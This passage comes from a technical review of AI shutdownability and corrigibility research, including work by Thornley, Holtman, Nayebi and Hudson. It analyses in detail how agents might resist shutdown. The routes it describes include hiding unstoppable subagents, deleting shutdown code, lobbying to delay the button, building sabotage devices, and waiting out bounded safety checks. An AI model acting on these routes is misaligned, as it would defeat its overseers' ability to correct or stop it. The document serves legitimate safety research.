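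The agent may not need a copy of itself. The construction software is an ordinary program that ignores a shutdown signal unless someone writes code to receive it. The agent could also run a model trained by another developer. Neither option requires the agent to change its own parameters, so overseers watching only for retraining would miss both.

### Building in the open

Finally, Thornley reuses his argument about managing the news. A neutral agent won't give anything up to hide its subagents, so he expects people to notice when it tries to build them, and to intervene.

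People may fail to notice that a very capable agent has built a subagent they cannot shut down, even if the agent hides nothing. If it writes more code than its overseers can check, they may not see that a program lacks a stop routine. The cheapest server for running a subagent may also be one that nobody monitors.

Like the robot that resists shutdown after good news, an agent can have reason to give up some utility to hide a subagent when people might remove the subagent and leave its creator running. Suppose a subagent is worth 5 units to its creator in a life of any length. People remove it 80% of the time if the agent builds it openly and 10% of the time if the agent hides it. Hiding it then adds 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 expected units given each length of life, and a neutral agent will give up anything less than that to hide it.

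Even when people notice, they may be too late, because shutting down the creator doesn't stop a subagent that is already running without a working shutdown channel. People then need another way to stop it. They could cut off the fuel to heavy machinery, but they may have no equivalent for a program that has spread to many servers.

Designers could train the agent to dislike building subagents that cannot be shut down. For ordinary resistance, Thornley needs only a weak aversion, because resisting already leaves the agent worse off. The aversion to building these subagents has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by leaving out a stop routine. An aversion worth 0.2 units is enough if the agent gains 0.1 units, but not if it gains 5.

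The experiments by Cullen and colleagues don't show whether training can produce a strong enough aversion, because their gridworld agents had no subagents to build. A more direct test would offer trained models a choice between a helper with a stop routine and a cheaper one without it, then increase the price difference.

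## Would the agent keep its shutdown behaviour if it could rewrite itself?

An agent that can edit its own code could remove whatever makes it respond to the shutdown button. A disposition is reflectively stable if an agent able to rewrite itself would choose to keep it. According to a standard argument, an agent's goals are reflectively stable. Suppose an agent that values only paperclips could install a patch to make it value staples instead. It expects to make 100 paperclips without the patch and none with it. It judges both futures by its current goals, so it doesn't install the patch. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, traces this argument to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work. In 2016 Tom Everitt and three co-authors proved a version of it for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves.

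The argument covers only what the agent's utility function values. Until someone presses the button, an indifferent agent ranks its actions by U_N alone, so it places no value on its shutdown code. If deleting the code frees memory and raises the value of the agent's work from 10 to 10.01, the agent deletes it, as Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues implies. If deleting it brings no gain, the agent has no reason either to delete it or to keep it.

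An indifferent agent therefore fails Arbital's requirement that it want to keep its shutdown function. Safe interruptibility doesn't address this, because Orseau and Armstrong assume an agent with a fixed learning rule, such as the Q-learning update. Suppose a Q-learning robot has an action that replaces its update rule with ordinary Sarsa's. Their theorem requires the robot to keep trying every action, so it will eventually try this one. It then becomes a Sarsa learner, which can learn to avoid interruptions.

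### Which correction term should the agent keep?

Self-modification causes a further problem for utility indifference, because the agent recalculates its correction term as its expectations change. Suppose an agent's work is equally likely to be worth 18 or 2, and shutdown is worth 0. The correction term is 10 now, and will be 18 or 2 once the agent learns what its work is worth.

If the agent's current utility function includes the current correction term, a press after bad news is worth 10 to the agent and continued work only 2. The agent would therefore like to rewrite itself so that its later self keeps this term, which is another way of managing the news. Its later self would then get the button pressed after bad news and prevent a press after good news, for an average of (18 + 10) ÷ 2 = 14 instead of 10.

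Designers can remove this motive by writing the later recalculations into the utility function from the start. But Arbital points out that the correction then makes up for any damage to the shutdown behaviour, so the agent again has no reason to keep its shutdown code.

### A reward function that the agent can lose

Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues reached their negative result partly because of how they modelled the agent. In their model, nothing can change the utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman instead makes the reward function part of the world, where the agent or anything else can alter it.

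At each step, the world consists of the agent's current reward function, r, and everything else. To judge an action, the agent predicts the next situation and the reward function, s, that it will have by then. It assumes that its later self will maximise s, but it scores that later behaviour by r. It then picks the action with the highest expected value of

(reward at this step, by r) + γ × (value, by r, of what an agent with reward function s would do next),

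where γ is the discount factor. If s would lead to different behaviour, that behaviour usually scores lower by r, so the agent has a reason not to replace r with s.

Holtman tests designs in a simulated car factory. The normal reward, R_N, gives the agent 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button to stop petrol production, the shutdown reward, R_S, subtracts 2 points for each petrol car and still gives 1 for each electric car. The agent can build ten cars per step, or build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction term, it lobbies for a later press whenever lobbying has any effect.

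Holtman's correction term is calculated from the situation at the moment of the press:

(what an agent with R_N would earn from here) − (what an agent with R_S would earn from here).

With this term, the agent didn't lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power tested. The calculation also accounts for good or bad luck before the press, which reduces the agent's motive to manage the news by having the button pressed after bad luck. In one simulation, the agent could stake a step's production on a gamble that doubled it after a win and wiped it out after a loss, and an arm pressed the button after a loss. An agent with a correction based on the one by Soares and colleagues gambled at every probability of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. Holtman's agent refused below 0.5, where the gamble would reduce production on average even without the arm.

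### Why the agent protects its shutdown goals

The same correction term gives the agent a reason to protect R_S. It subtracts what an agent with an *intact* R_S would earn, even if the agent has altered its own R_S. Suppose an agent with R_N could still earn 100 at the time of a press, and one with an intact R_S could earn 60. If the agent has altered its R_S, its behaviour will be worth only 40 under the original R_S. The last column of the table describes a different trick involving a sabotage device.

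| | R_S intact | R_S altered | Sabotage device |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent earns after the press, by the original R_S | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Added: what an agent with R_N would earn | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Subtracted: what an agent with an intact R_S would earn | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 160 |

Altering R_S reduces the total by 20, and the correction doesn't make up for the loss. Holtman proves that if two actions are the same except that one alters R_S in a way that would change behaviour, the agent prefers the other, as long as there is some chance that the button will be pressed.

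This proof covers only cases in which the agent gives up nothing by keeping R_S. If we ignore the discount and the probability of a press is 0.5, the agent's expected loss from altering R_S is 10, so it would alter R_S for any larger gain. If the agent thinks the chance of a press is one in a million, a gain of 0.0001 is enough. The protection is therefore weakest in an agent that doesn't expect anyone to use the button.

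The correction also gives the agent no reason to protect the equipment it needs to follow R_S. If that equipment breaks, an agent with an intact R_S would earn less too, so the correction subtracts less, which makes up for the loss. In one simulation, the agent could have protected its electric car production from a later breakdown by building one fewer petrol car, but it didn't. Soon after the button press, it could no longer build electric cars, and it built nothing because petrol cars would now lose it points.

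Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward. The penalty applies whenever an agent with R_S couldn't earn a set minimum in the current situation. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

Holtman's design gets around Theorem 6 by changing its assumptions. In the theorem, the correction subtracts whatever reward the agent expects from shutdown, so it cancels the loss from any kind of damage to the shutdown behaviour. Holtman's correction uses an intact R_S for comparison, and the penalty makes the normal goals depend on shutdown too. How well the design protects shutdown code depends on where the code is. The agent has a reason to keep code that is part of the reward function, but only the penalty protects a separate routine that stops the motors, and only up to the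 set minimum.

Holtman uses this difference to protect the button. The agent's core would check for regular signed messages giving it permission to keep using R_N, and would treat their absence as a button press. People could then stop the agent by stopping the messages. Because the check is inside the core, the agent would have the same reason to protect it as the rest of its reward function. The agent could still defeat the check by stealing the signing key, so people would have to make the key very hard to steal.

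### What the restriction to friendly worlds leaves out

According to Holtman's main theorem, the agent acts exactly like an agent with the normal reward, including the penalty, until people press the button, and exactly like an agent with R_S afterwards. Holtman assumes in the proof that an agent with any of these reward functions chooses actions that leave its function unchanged. The theorem therefore takes for granted a large part of what a designer would want to know, which is whether the agent would keep its shutdown behaviour if it could rewrite itself.

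Holtman calls worlds that violate this premise hostile. In one example, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, and no design can remain safe. In another, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. In the simulations, the agent refused an offer of four cars but accepted six. It then deleted the term and lobbied to delay the button press.

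Even without a bribe from an enemy, the agent would have the same reason to delete the correction term if a version without it ran faster and built six more cars. The premise therefore also excludes ordinary situations in which keeping a safety feature would lose the agent more utility than deleting it.

Designers can make the agent demand more in exchange for a change to its reward function by adding a direct penalty for any such change. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the agent refused an offer of 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. Holtman warns that such an agent might divert a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely events, such as meteorite strikes. It would also be easy to blackmail. Suppose someone threatens to change its reward function unless it hands over two petrol cars, worth 4 points. The agent will hand them over if it thinks the threat has more than a one in 2,500 chance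 (4 ÷ 10,000) of being carried out.

The proof also assumes that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent contains. Without this assumption, the agent can exploit the correction term, as the last column of the table shows. It builds a device that would ruin production if it detected an agent with only R_S. The real agent has the combined reward function, so the device never goes off. But it would go off in the hypothetical case that the correction term uses for comparison, so the amount subtracted falls from 60 to 0 and the total rises to 160. In simulations, the agent built such a device and then lobbied for an earlier press.

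Holtman found this problem while trying to complete the proof and repaired it by changing the hypothetical case so that no device can distinguish the two agents. The repaired design still requires the agent to preserve its reward function.

Holtman concludes that the agent can meet all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues, but the theorem proves only two of them: shutting down after a press and otherwise doing the normal work. For the rest, Holtman relies on building the button so that interfering with it takes significant resources, and on expecting advanced agents to prefer subagents they can stop and redirect. Soares and colleagues wanted those properties to follow from the utility function, so Holtman only partly solves their problem.

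### A money pump for an agent with gaps

A different worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences might fill in the gaps because they leave it open to bad trades. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have kept. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This person trades A for C, trades C for B, and then pays to get A back. Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to defend every axiom of expected utility theory.

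A POST-agent can lose out in a similar way. Suppose it will have a long life in which it makes five paperclips. Someone offers to swap this for a short life with three, and then to swap the short life for a long one with four. The agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, so it might accept both offers. If it tosses a coin to decide each time, it accepts both a quarter of the time and ends up with a long life and four paperclips instead of five. Its preferences allow this loss but don't force it, whereas the person with circular preferences wants to make each trade.

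An agent that foresees the loss could prevent it by completing its preferences. For example, it could decide that any long life is better than any short one, and refuse the first swap. It would then no longer satisfy POST, and by Thornley's First Theorem it would try to prevent a button press when it could do so without giving anything up.

### The case for completing preferences in advance

John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences don't make an agent do worse by its own standards. Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise, and Wentworth and David Lorell argue the opposite in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine sharing a pizza and trading it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap for anchovy,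 and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni. If they can only get pepperoni by first trading for anchovy, they can get stuck with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni.

They can do better by signing a contract in which each gives up one veto. If one kind of swap comes up more often than the other, they can randomise whether each promise takes effect, with odds that keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. The contract then turns some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni ones and changes nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with gaps of this kind can gain by making similar commitments until it behaves like an expected utility maximiser.

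The same reasoning applies to lengths of life. Suppose a POST-agent is equally likely to face either of two situations. In one, it is going to have a long life with four paperclips and can swap it for a short life with three. In the other, it is going to have that short life and can swap it for a long life with five. It has four possible policies:

| Policy | Result in the first situation | Result in the second situation |
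|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Long life, 4 | Short life, 3 |
| Accept both swaps | Short life, 3 | Long life, 5 |
| Accept only the longer life | Long life, 4 | Long life, 5 |
| Accept only the shorter life | Short life, 3 | Short life, 3 |

Accepting both swaps is better than refusing both, because the agent has a short life equally often and makes five paperclips instead of four in its long lives. So an agent that refuses every swap it doesn't positively prefer has a reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that designers can't use incomplete preferences to make agents safe to shut down unless they find a way around this argument.

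Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch. They note that its agents think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and suggest that this can still be realistic if a designer or a training process adjusts the preferences beforehand. This matters for trained agents because training could close the gaps in their preferences even if the agents never chose to.

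### Avoiding bad trades without closing the gaps

If an agent can avoid money pumps despite the gaps in its preferences, it has no reason to fill those gaps. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows agents must either maximise expected utility or accept avoidable losses. In the later paper on POST, Thornley relies on resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it. An agent can plan never to accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It can then swap its long life with five paperclips for the short life, but it will refuse a later offer of the long life with four.

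Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, because it makes the agent's choice between two options depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to people building an agent, who need to know only whether they can train it to keep to its plans.

Petersen (2023) develops a related rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent looks ahead at the plans still open to it, rules out any that are worse than another, and can follow any of the rest. Of the four policies in the table, the rule excludes only refusing both swaps. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and that the rule never makes it choose against its preferences. The agent therefore has no available commitment that it would prefer to the plans the rule already allows.

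In a comment on the article, Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks one of several plans. From then on, it acts as if its preferences were complete. In the table, for example, it could pick the policy of always taking the longer life. Wentworth worries that an agent might similarly pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then actively stop people from changing the outcome.

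Petersen argues that choosing a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk toward one of them. Once it starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone the other way. This is a good answer to what the agent prefers, but it is less helpful to people who want to stop an agent that has already set off. They are better protected if the agent is also neutral, because then it won't give anything up to defend its plan against them.

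The gaps can also close partly when the agent meets choices it hadn't foreseen. Suppose it chooses a long life with three paperclips over a short one with five, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap to a short life with four. Four is worse than the five it turned down, so the rule makes it refuse this swap every time, as it would if it preferred the longer life.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect by grouping outcomes that the agent can compare with one another. However many choices the agent faces, at least one outcome from each group remains an option. If a POST-agent can compare all lives of the same length, each length forms one group, and the guarantee covers the best life of each length. This gives limited reassurance, because people will often want to shut an agent down when neither stopping nor continuing leads to the best life of its length. Petersen accepts that gaps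 may partly close, and says the question is whether they close in a way that matters.

### Would the agent keep its plans and its neutrality?

Resolute choice is a disposition that a self-modifying agent could delete. Suppose the agent has swapped its long life with five paperclips for a short one and plans to refuse the long life with four. It has no preference between the two lives it can still have, so it would neither gain nor lose by deleting the plan. Its preferences therefore don't protect the plan in the way Arbital requires. The problem is worse for an agent whose plans require it to choose against its later preferences, because it will have a motive to delete those plans when the time comes.

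Designers would therefore have to train the agent to keep to its plans. The DReST reward function wouldn't teach this by itself, because it works only if the agent can't remember which lengths it chose before. But to keep to its plan, the agent has to remember what it has turned down.

There is a better case that neutrality is reflectively stable. Take the earlier agent that won't give up its 1 coin for a better chance of surviving to earn 1,000 more. Suppose it could turn itself into an ordinary maximiser, which would give up the coin. It would then have 0 coins in a short life and 1,000 in a long one, whereas if it stayed neutral it would have 1 and 1,001. A neutral agent compares these amounts separately for each length of life, so it prefers to stay neutral.

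The exception is managing the news. In Thornley's example, a neutral agent would pay up to about $0.42 for a robot that resists the agent's shutdown after good news. The agent could get the same benefit by editing a few lines of its own code so that it resists shutdown after good news, which may be much cheaper than building a robot. Thornley's point that such commitments use resources is therefore less reassuring for an agent that can easily edit itself.

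A neutral agent won't give up anything it values to hide the edit, so people may notice it before the news arrives. But they would have to recognise what the edit does, and no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will still obey its shutdown button.

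## Have later designs proved more, and under what assumptions?

Even without a general test for obedience, designers can define it precisely and try to prove that a particular design has it. *Human Control* defines a property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- Obedience means that if people ask the agent to shut down, it and its subagents are certain to do so.
- Vigilance means that people ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off if the agent stopped. An agent can mislead or distract people, so it has to behave in a way that keeps them vigilant.
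- Caution means that shutting the agent down would leave people, on average, no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

The caution requirement rules out agents that make shutdown too harmful to request. For example, if an agent took over a hospital's equipment so completely that stopping it would kill patients, a vigilant doctor would never ask it to stop, so the agent would never have to disobey.

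The paper proves that a shutdown instructable agent gives people an average utility of at least 0. Suppose letting the agent continue is worth 4 in half of all cases and −6 in the other half, people can tell which case they are in, and stopping is worth 0. Vigilant people stop the agent in the bad cases, so the average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. If nobody could stop it, the average would be −1.

The definition still permits some manipulation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. People are better off on balance, so a vigilant person wouldn't stop it.

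### When indifference is enough

The full definition requires the agent to obey even requests that people would never make in practice. A weaker version covers only requests that have some chance of occurring. Suppose people only ask the agent to stop during office hours. An agent that would ignore a request at night meets the weaker definition, because no such request ever comes. If the company later starts a night shift, the agent may ignore requests to stop from the people working it.

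Proposition 16 of *Human Control* gives four conditions under which utility indifference produces the weak version:

1. Every first action that is best for the agent's normal work, given that no request comes, leaves people vigilant.
2. After every such action, the agent can still obey the requests that people actually make.
3. Whatever the agent does, people might or might not ask it to stop.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down does no net harm.

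If the penalty for continuing after a request is large enough, the agent shuts down whenever people ask. It achieves only the weak version because its shutdown utility counts only when a request arrives, so how it would respond to a request that never comes doesn't affect its expected utility. An agent with causal indifference instead plans for a request imposed from outside the situation, so it achieves the full version under that design's own conditions.

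The four conditions assume most of what this proof concludes. Condition 1 rules out an agent that manipulates people into staying silent. Condition 2 rules out unstoppable subagents and agents that have deleted their shutdown code. Indifference is used only for the last step, which shows that an agent still able to stop does so when asked.

The paper also proposes an algorithm that picks the best policy for the task from among those that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. The proof that it works follows directly from the definition. But vigilance and caution depend on people's true utility function, so designers would have to know that function to apply the algorithm exactly. The paper acknowledges that designers who knew it could instead build an agent to maximise it. It suggests approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or penalising large or irreversible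 effects, but leaves open whether these are close enough.

### An assistant with private information

Vigilant people can still make poor decisions if the agent has information that they lack. The partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues models this situation. A human and an AI assistant each observe part of the world's state. The assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for the human's decision, or shut itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. Both receive the same payoff, so they have the same goal.

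In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the assistant has code that works on only one of them. The user knows which system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which system the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

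| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer with the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with the old system refuses, because running the code would be worth (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 on average. A user with the new system agrees. The average payoff is therefore (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and waits only when it has new-system code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. This is the best the two can do, so an assistant with the right goals and a perfectly rational user still bypasses its off switch half the time.

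Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant wait less often. Designers therefore can't assume that informing people better will make an agent more willing to accept shutdown.

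These results assume a single round in which asking the human carries no penalty and both players know the rules of the game.

### Safety terms that outrank the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adds messages from the assistant to this game and gives the assistant a reason to wait that doesn't depend on the payoff. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, with the largest weight on the first:

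| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or shutting itself off |
| Switch access | 0, minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise |
| Caution | 0, minus the average change in a set of measures of what remains possible |
| Task | Between −B and B |

The weights have to be far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety terms. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the smallest side effect that should count scores −0.1. If the task has a weight of 1, caution needs a weight above 200, because avoiding that side effect must matter more than the full task range of 20. Weights of 340, 230, 220, 210 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions. If the assistant acts alone instead of waiting, it loses 2 × 340 = 680 on deference. It could gain at most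 440 + 210 + 20 = 670 on truthfulness, caution and the task together, so it waits.

By Nayebi's single-round theorem, every optimal policy then waits whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids side effects, and does the task as well as possible within those limits. This holds however information is divided between the two players, and even if the human is irrational.

In the file example, Nayebi's assistant also waits when it has old-system code. If it can't tell the user which code it has, the average payoff falls from 1.75 to 1. If it can, the user makes all four decisions with full information, and the average rises to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Deference therefore loses value only when the assistant knows something it can't tell the user.

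The first term rewards waiting, so the conclusion that the assistant waits nearly restates it. The theorem adds the sizes of the weights that make this term outweigh the others, but it doesn't provide the measures themselves. An assistant that has learned to treat "the switch works" as "the light on the switch is green" will keep the light green whether or not the switch works.

Nayebi says openly that learning each term accurately is the remaining problem, and bounds the effect of errors. In a single round, the chance that the assistant acts without permission, shuts itself off, lies or causes a side effect is at most

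(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error).

The three Δs are safety margins, which measure how far the weights exceed the required minimum. In the example they are 10, 210 and 1, so the first bracket is about 1.1, and a total error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of about 1.1%. But the assistant's utility can vary from −1,010 to 570, so an error of 0.01 is less than one part in 100,000 of that range.

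The paper's summary describes the learned terms as having a small mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history, including ones that never appeared in training. Developers can estimate an average error by testing, but tests can't rule out one large error in an unusual situation, such as when the assistant has found a new way to disable its switch.

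### What happens over many rounds

Nayebi's multi-round theorem covers agents that can start other agents by defining the "spawn" action so that every new agent inherits the same five terms. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent would choose to build obedient subagents. In the construction example, the crane software is an ordinary program with no utility function, so it can't inherit the terms. If an agent can write and run such a program through some other action, the definition of spawning gives no protection.

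The theorem again bounds the chance of failure, but it requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain or lose in later rounds. With a discount factor of γ, this amount is

2 × (largest absolute utility in one round) × γ ÷ (1 − γ).

The margin for caution is smaller than the weight on caution. The largest absolute utility is more than four times that weight, because it includes all four safety weights and caution has the smallest. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ ÷ (1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9 whatever the weights are. An agent with such a low discount factor values a reward ten rounds away at less than a three-billionth of the same reward now, so it does almost no long-term planning and therefore has little reason to resist shutdown.

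The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. It multiplies the error by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …,

with one term for each round. If γ is 0.05, this factor is 421 after three rounds and about 539 billion after ten. Heavy discounting causes this growth, because a failure in a late round reduces the agent's total utility by very little. A planner that is only slightly worse than optimal may therefore fail often in late rounds. A bound on a probability is of no use once it exceeds 1.

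Two other guarantees in the theorem are weak. Nayebi represents gradual loss of control by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). Over ten rounds, this bound allows up to a 98.8% chance that the meter passes one half. The guarantee that people benefit holds only if the agent's worst safe history yields an expected task utility of at least B, but B is the most that any round can yield.

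A theorem with such conditions currently gives little assurance about an agent that plans over hundreds of steps, but it may still be a useful starting point, since better proofs could tighten the bounds.

### Changing the button's odds or the agent's own values

In a revised version from February 2026, Nayebi adds two measures to the caution term. One tracks whether the agent's five terms and their weights have changed, so an agent that rewrites its own values, or gets someone else to do so, loses more than it could gain from the task. This addresses self-modification directly, provided that the agent recognises which edits change its values. An edit that leaves the list of terms alone but damages the program that calculates them might not count as a change.

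The other measure is meant to penalise any change the agent makes to the chance of a button press, relative to doing nothing at that step. As written, the formula uses the highest probability of shutdown over everything the agent's surroundings might do. It would therefore register a locked door in front of the button, but apparently not a person whom the agent had talked out of pressing it, because that person could still press it. The truthfulness term covers lies, and Nayebi expects the caution term to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. That leaves honest persuasion and distraction uncovered when they have no irreversible effects.

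The 2025 version of Nayebi's paper calls the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggests a way to measure each term in current language models. The 2026 version says the results aren't a ready-to-use solution for such models.

### Can anyone check a modified agent?

If someone hacks the agent, its values may no longer be the ones in the theorems. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

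For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P in the background, disables its off switch if P finishes, and otherwise does nothing. This agent misbehaves if and only if P finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Nayebi extends the result to checkers aided by existing methods of supervising capable AI systems, such as debates between models. But the theorem concerns a single checker that has to work for all programs, so it doesn't prevent designers from proving that one particular agent is safe, or from allowing only agents of a kind they can check.

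The problem becomes solvable if the check covers only a fixed number of steps ahead. Nayebi proves that an efficient randomised procedure can then decide whether an agent is safe for that long. An outsider can also verify the result without learning the model's parameters or its users' data.

This result has two main limits in practice. An agent that passes a check of 1,000 steps may disable its switch at step 1,001, and an agent that understands the check has a reason to wait until it ends. The procedure also needs a complete description of the environment, which developers have for a simulated test but not for a company's network and the people who use it.

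### Strict ranking

A large weight on obeying shutdown instructions works only while the task's value stays within known limits. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues instead for a strict ranking, in which no amount of task value can make up for disobeying. A ranking like this, where one consideration outweighs any quantity of another, is called non-Archimedean.

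The paper starts with a robot that receives a bonus for following the human's instruction to shut down or keep running. Suppose a task is worth at most 10 and the bonus is 11. The robot won't block a shutdown to finish one task, because it would gain at most 10 and lose 11. But if blocking the shutdown lets it finish three tasks worth 10 each, it gains 30 and loses only 11, so it blocks the shutdown. Any finite bonus fails if there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus also fails, because every obedient option then has the same infinite value and the robot can't rank good work above bad.

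The paper solves this by giving the robot two scores for each option, one for how well the option follows the instruction and one for its task value. The robot compares task value only when options tie on the first score. As a result, it never blocks a shutdown when told to stop and never causes one when told to keep running, and it still prefers better work to worse.

The proof assumes that the robot can choose how to respond to the human's instruction but can't influence what the instruction will be, so the result doesn't cover an agent that changes the button probability. The paper also leaves out time, and notes that an agent might accept a loss now to be able to manipulate its button later. Its model doesn't include subagents or changes to the robot's own ranking.

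Strict ranking also becomes harder to use when outcomes are uncertain. In the proof, each option either follows the instruction or doesn't. If the robot instead gave its chance of shutting down properly strict priority over its work, it would abandon all its work for any improvement in that chance, so it could keep checking endlessly. The paper notes a similar problem with a strict rule against killing, which might stop a robot from ever driving a car. It treats shutdown as easier to handle, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects.

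In this paper, unlike in Thornley's proposal, the incomplete preferences belong to the human, who may be unable to rank two options when each does better on a different criterion. A human forced to choose anyway may choose differently on different occasions, which will look irrational to the robot. A robot that is certain of its model of the human then has no reason to defer. The paper proves that letting the human leave such options unranked restores the robot's reason to defer to a rational human. The shutdown proof doesn't use incomplete preferences, and the paper notes only that designers could combine them with a strict ranking.

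### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes how an agent with almost any goal earns reward. The aim is for the agent to accept updates to its goal, including shutdown, when people send them through approved channels.

The method first lets the agent refuse an update without penalty, so the agent has no reason to try to prevent the request. Hudson then changes the reward so that the agent accepts. The reward for each action is the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts them.

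Suppose an agent can walk straight to its target past a square where people may ask it to shut down, or take a detour to a button that prevents the request. With δ = 1, the rewards might be:

| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 3 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Take the detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
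| Take the detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight and refuses. Under the new reward, it goes straight and accepts.

The new agent is also myopic, meaning it maximises only the reward for its current choice. It can still act with foresight, because the reward contains a prediction of each action's long-term value. Hudson proves that making the agent's goal immune to approved updates would never change which actions it considers best. Until the first request, the agent also does as well by the original goal as the original agent would. In the coin example of Soares and colleagues, this agent gains nothing from an arm that presses the button on tails, because it values the arm as if it would refuse the resulting shutdown.

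The proof assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Holtman's design needed a similar assumption. The proof's more important assumption is that the agent would lose nothing by refusing. Suppose people would respond to a refusal by cutting the power, so that going straight and refusing is worth only 3. Going straight and accepting then earns 3 + 1 = 4, while taking the detour and accepting still earns 10, so the agent takes the detour to prevent the request. Designers therefore have to make the agent predict that it could refuse safely, even though they would want to stop any agent that did refuse.

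The transformed agent also shares some faults with an indifferent one. It doesn't prepare for a shutdown, because it values each action as if it would refuse. It also has no reason to avoid blocking a request if it loses nothing by doing so. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel causes the agent at least a slight loss, but this doesn't help if the agent gains more than it loses by dismantling the channel.

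For subagents, Hudson extends the power of refusal to updates for every agent that the first one creates, and adds a penalty for creating incorrigible agents, set higher than anything the agent could gain by doing so. An agent that would save 0.01 with machinery that doesn't respond to the button would then build machinery that stops. But the theorem assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson suggests approximating this list in the short term by actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, which would leave out ordinary crane software.

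Hudson's theorem on self-modification relies on the agent receiving its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so changing its goal or its method of scoring can't raise that reward. This removes one motive for tampering, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its new goal. Suppose an upgrade raises the value of its work from 10 to 10.01 and also restores its original goal. The prediction inside the reward already assumes that the agent will pursue the original goal, so restoring it doesn't reduce the reward for the upgrade. The agent installs the upgrade for the extra 0.01. The penalty for creating incorrigible agents could prevent this, but only if the designers had put the upgrade on their list.

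Hudson tested the method in a gridworld where a square on the way to the target sent an approved shutdown request 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests, or 92% when the designers had turned off a second, unapproved source of shutdowns. Agents in each of the four comparison designs accepted it in less than 10% of tests. Agents that couldn't refuse shutdown usually went to the button that prevented the request.

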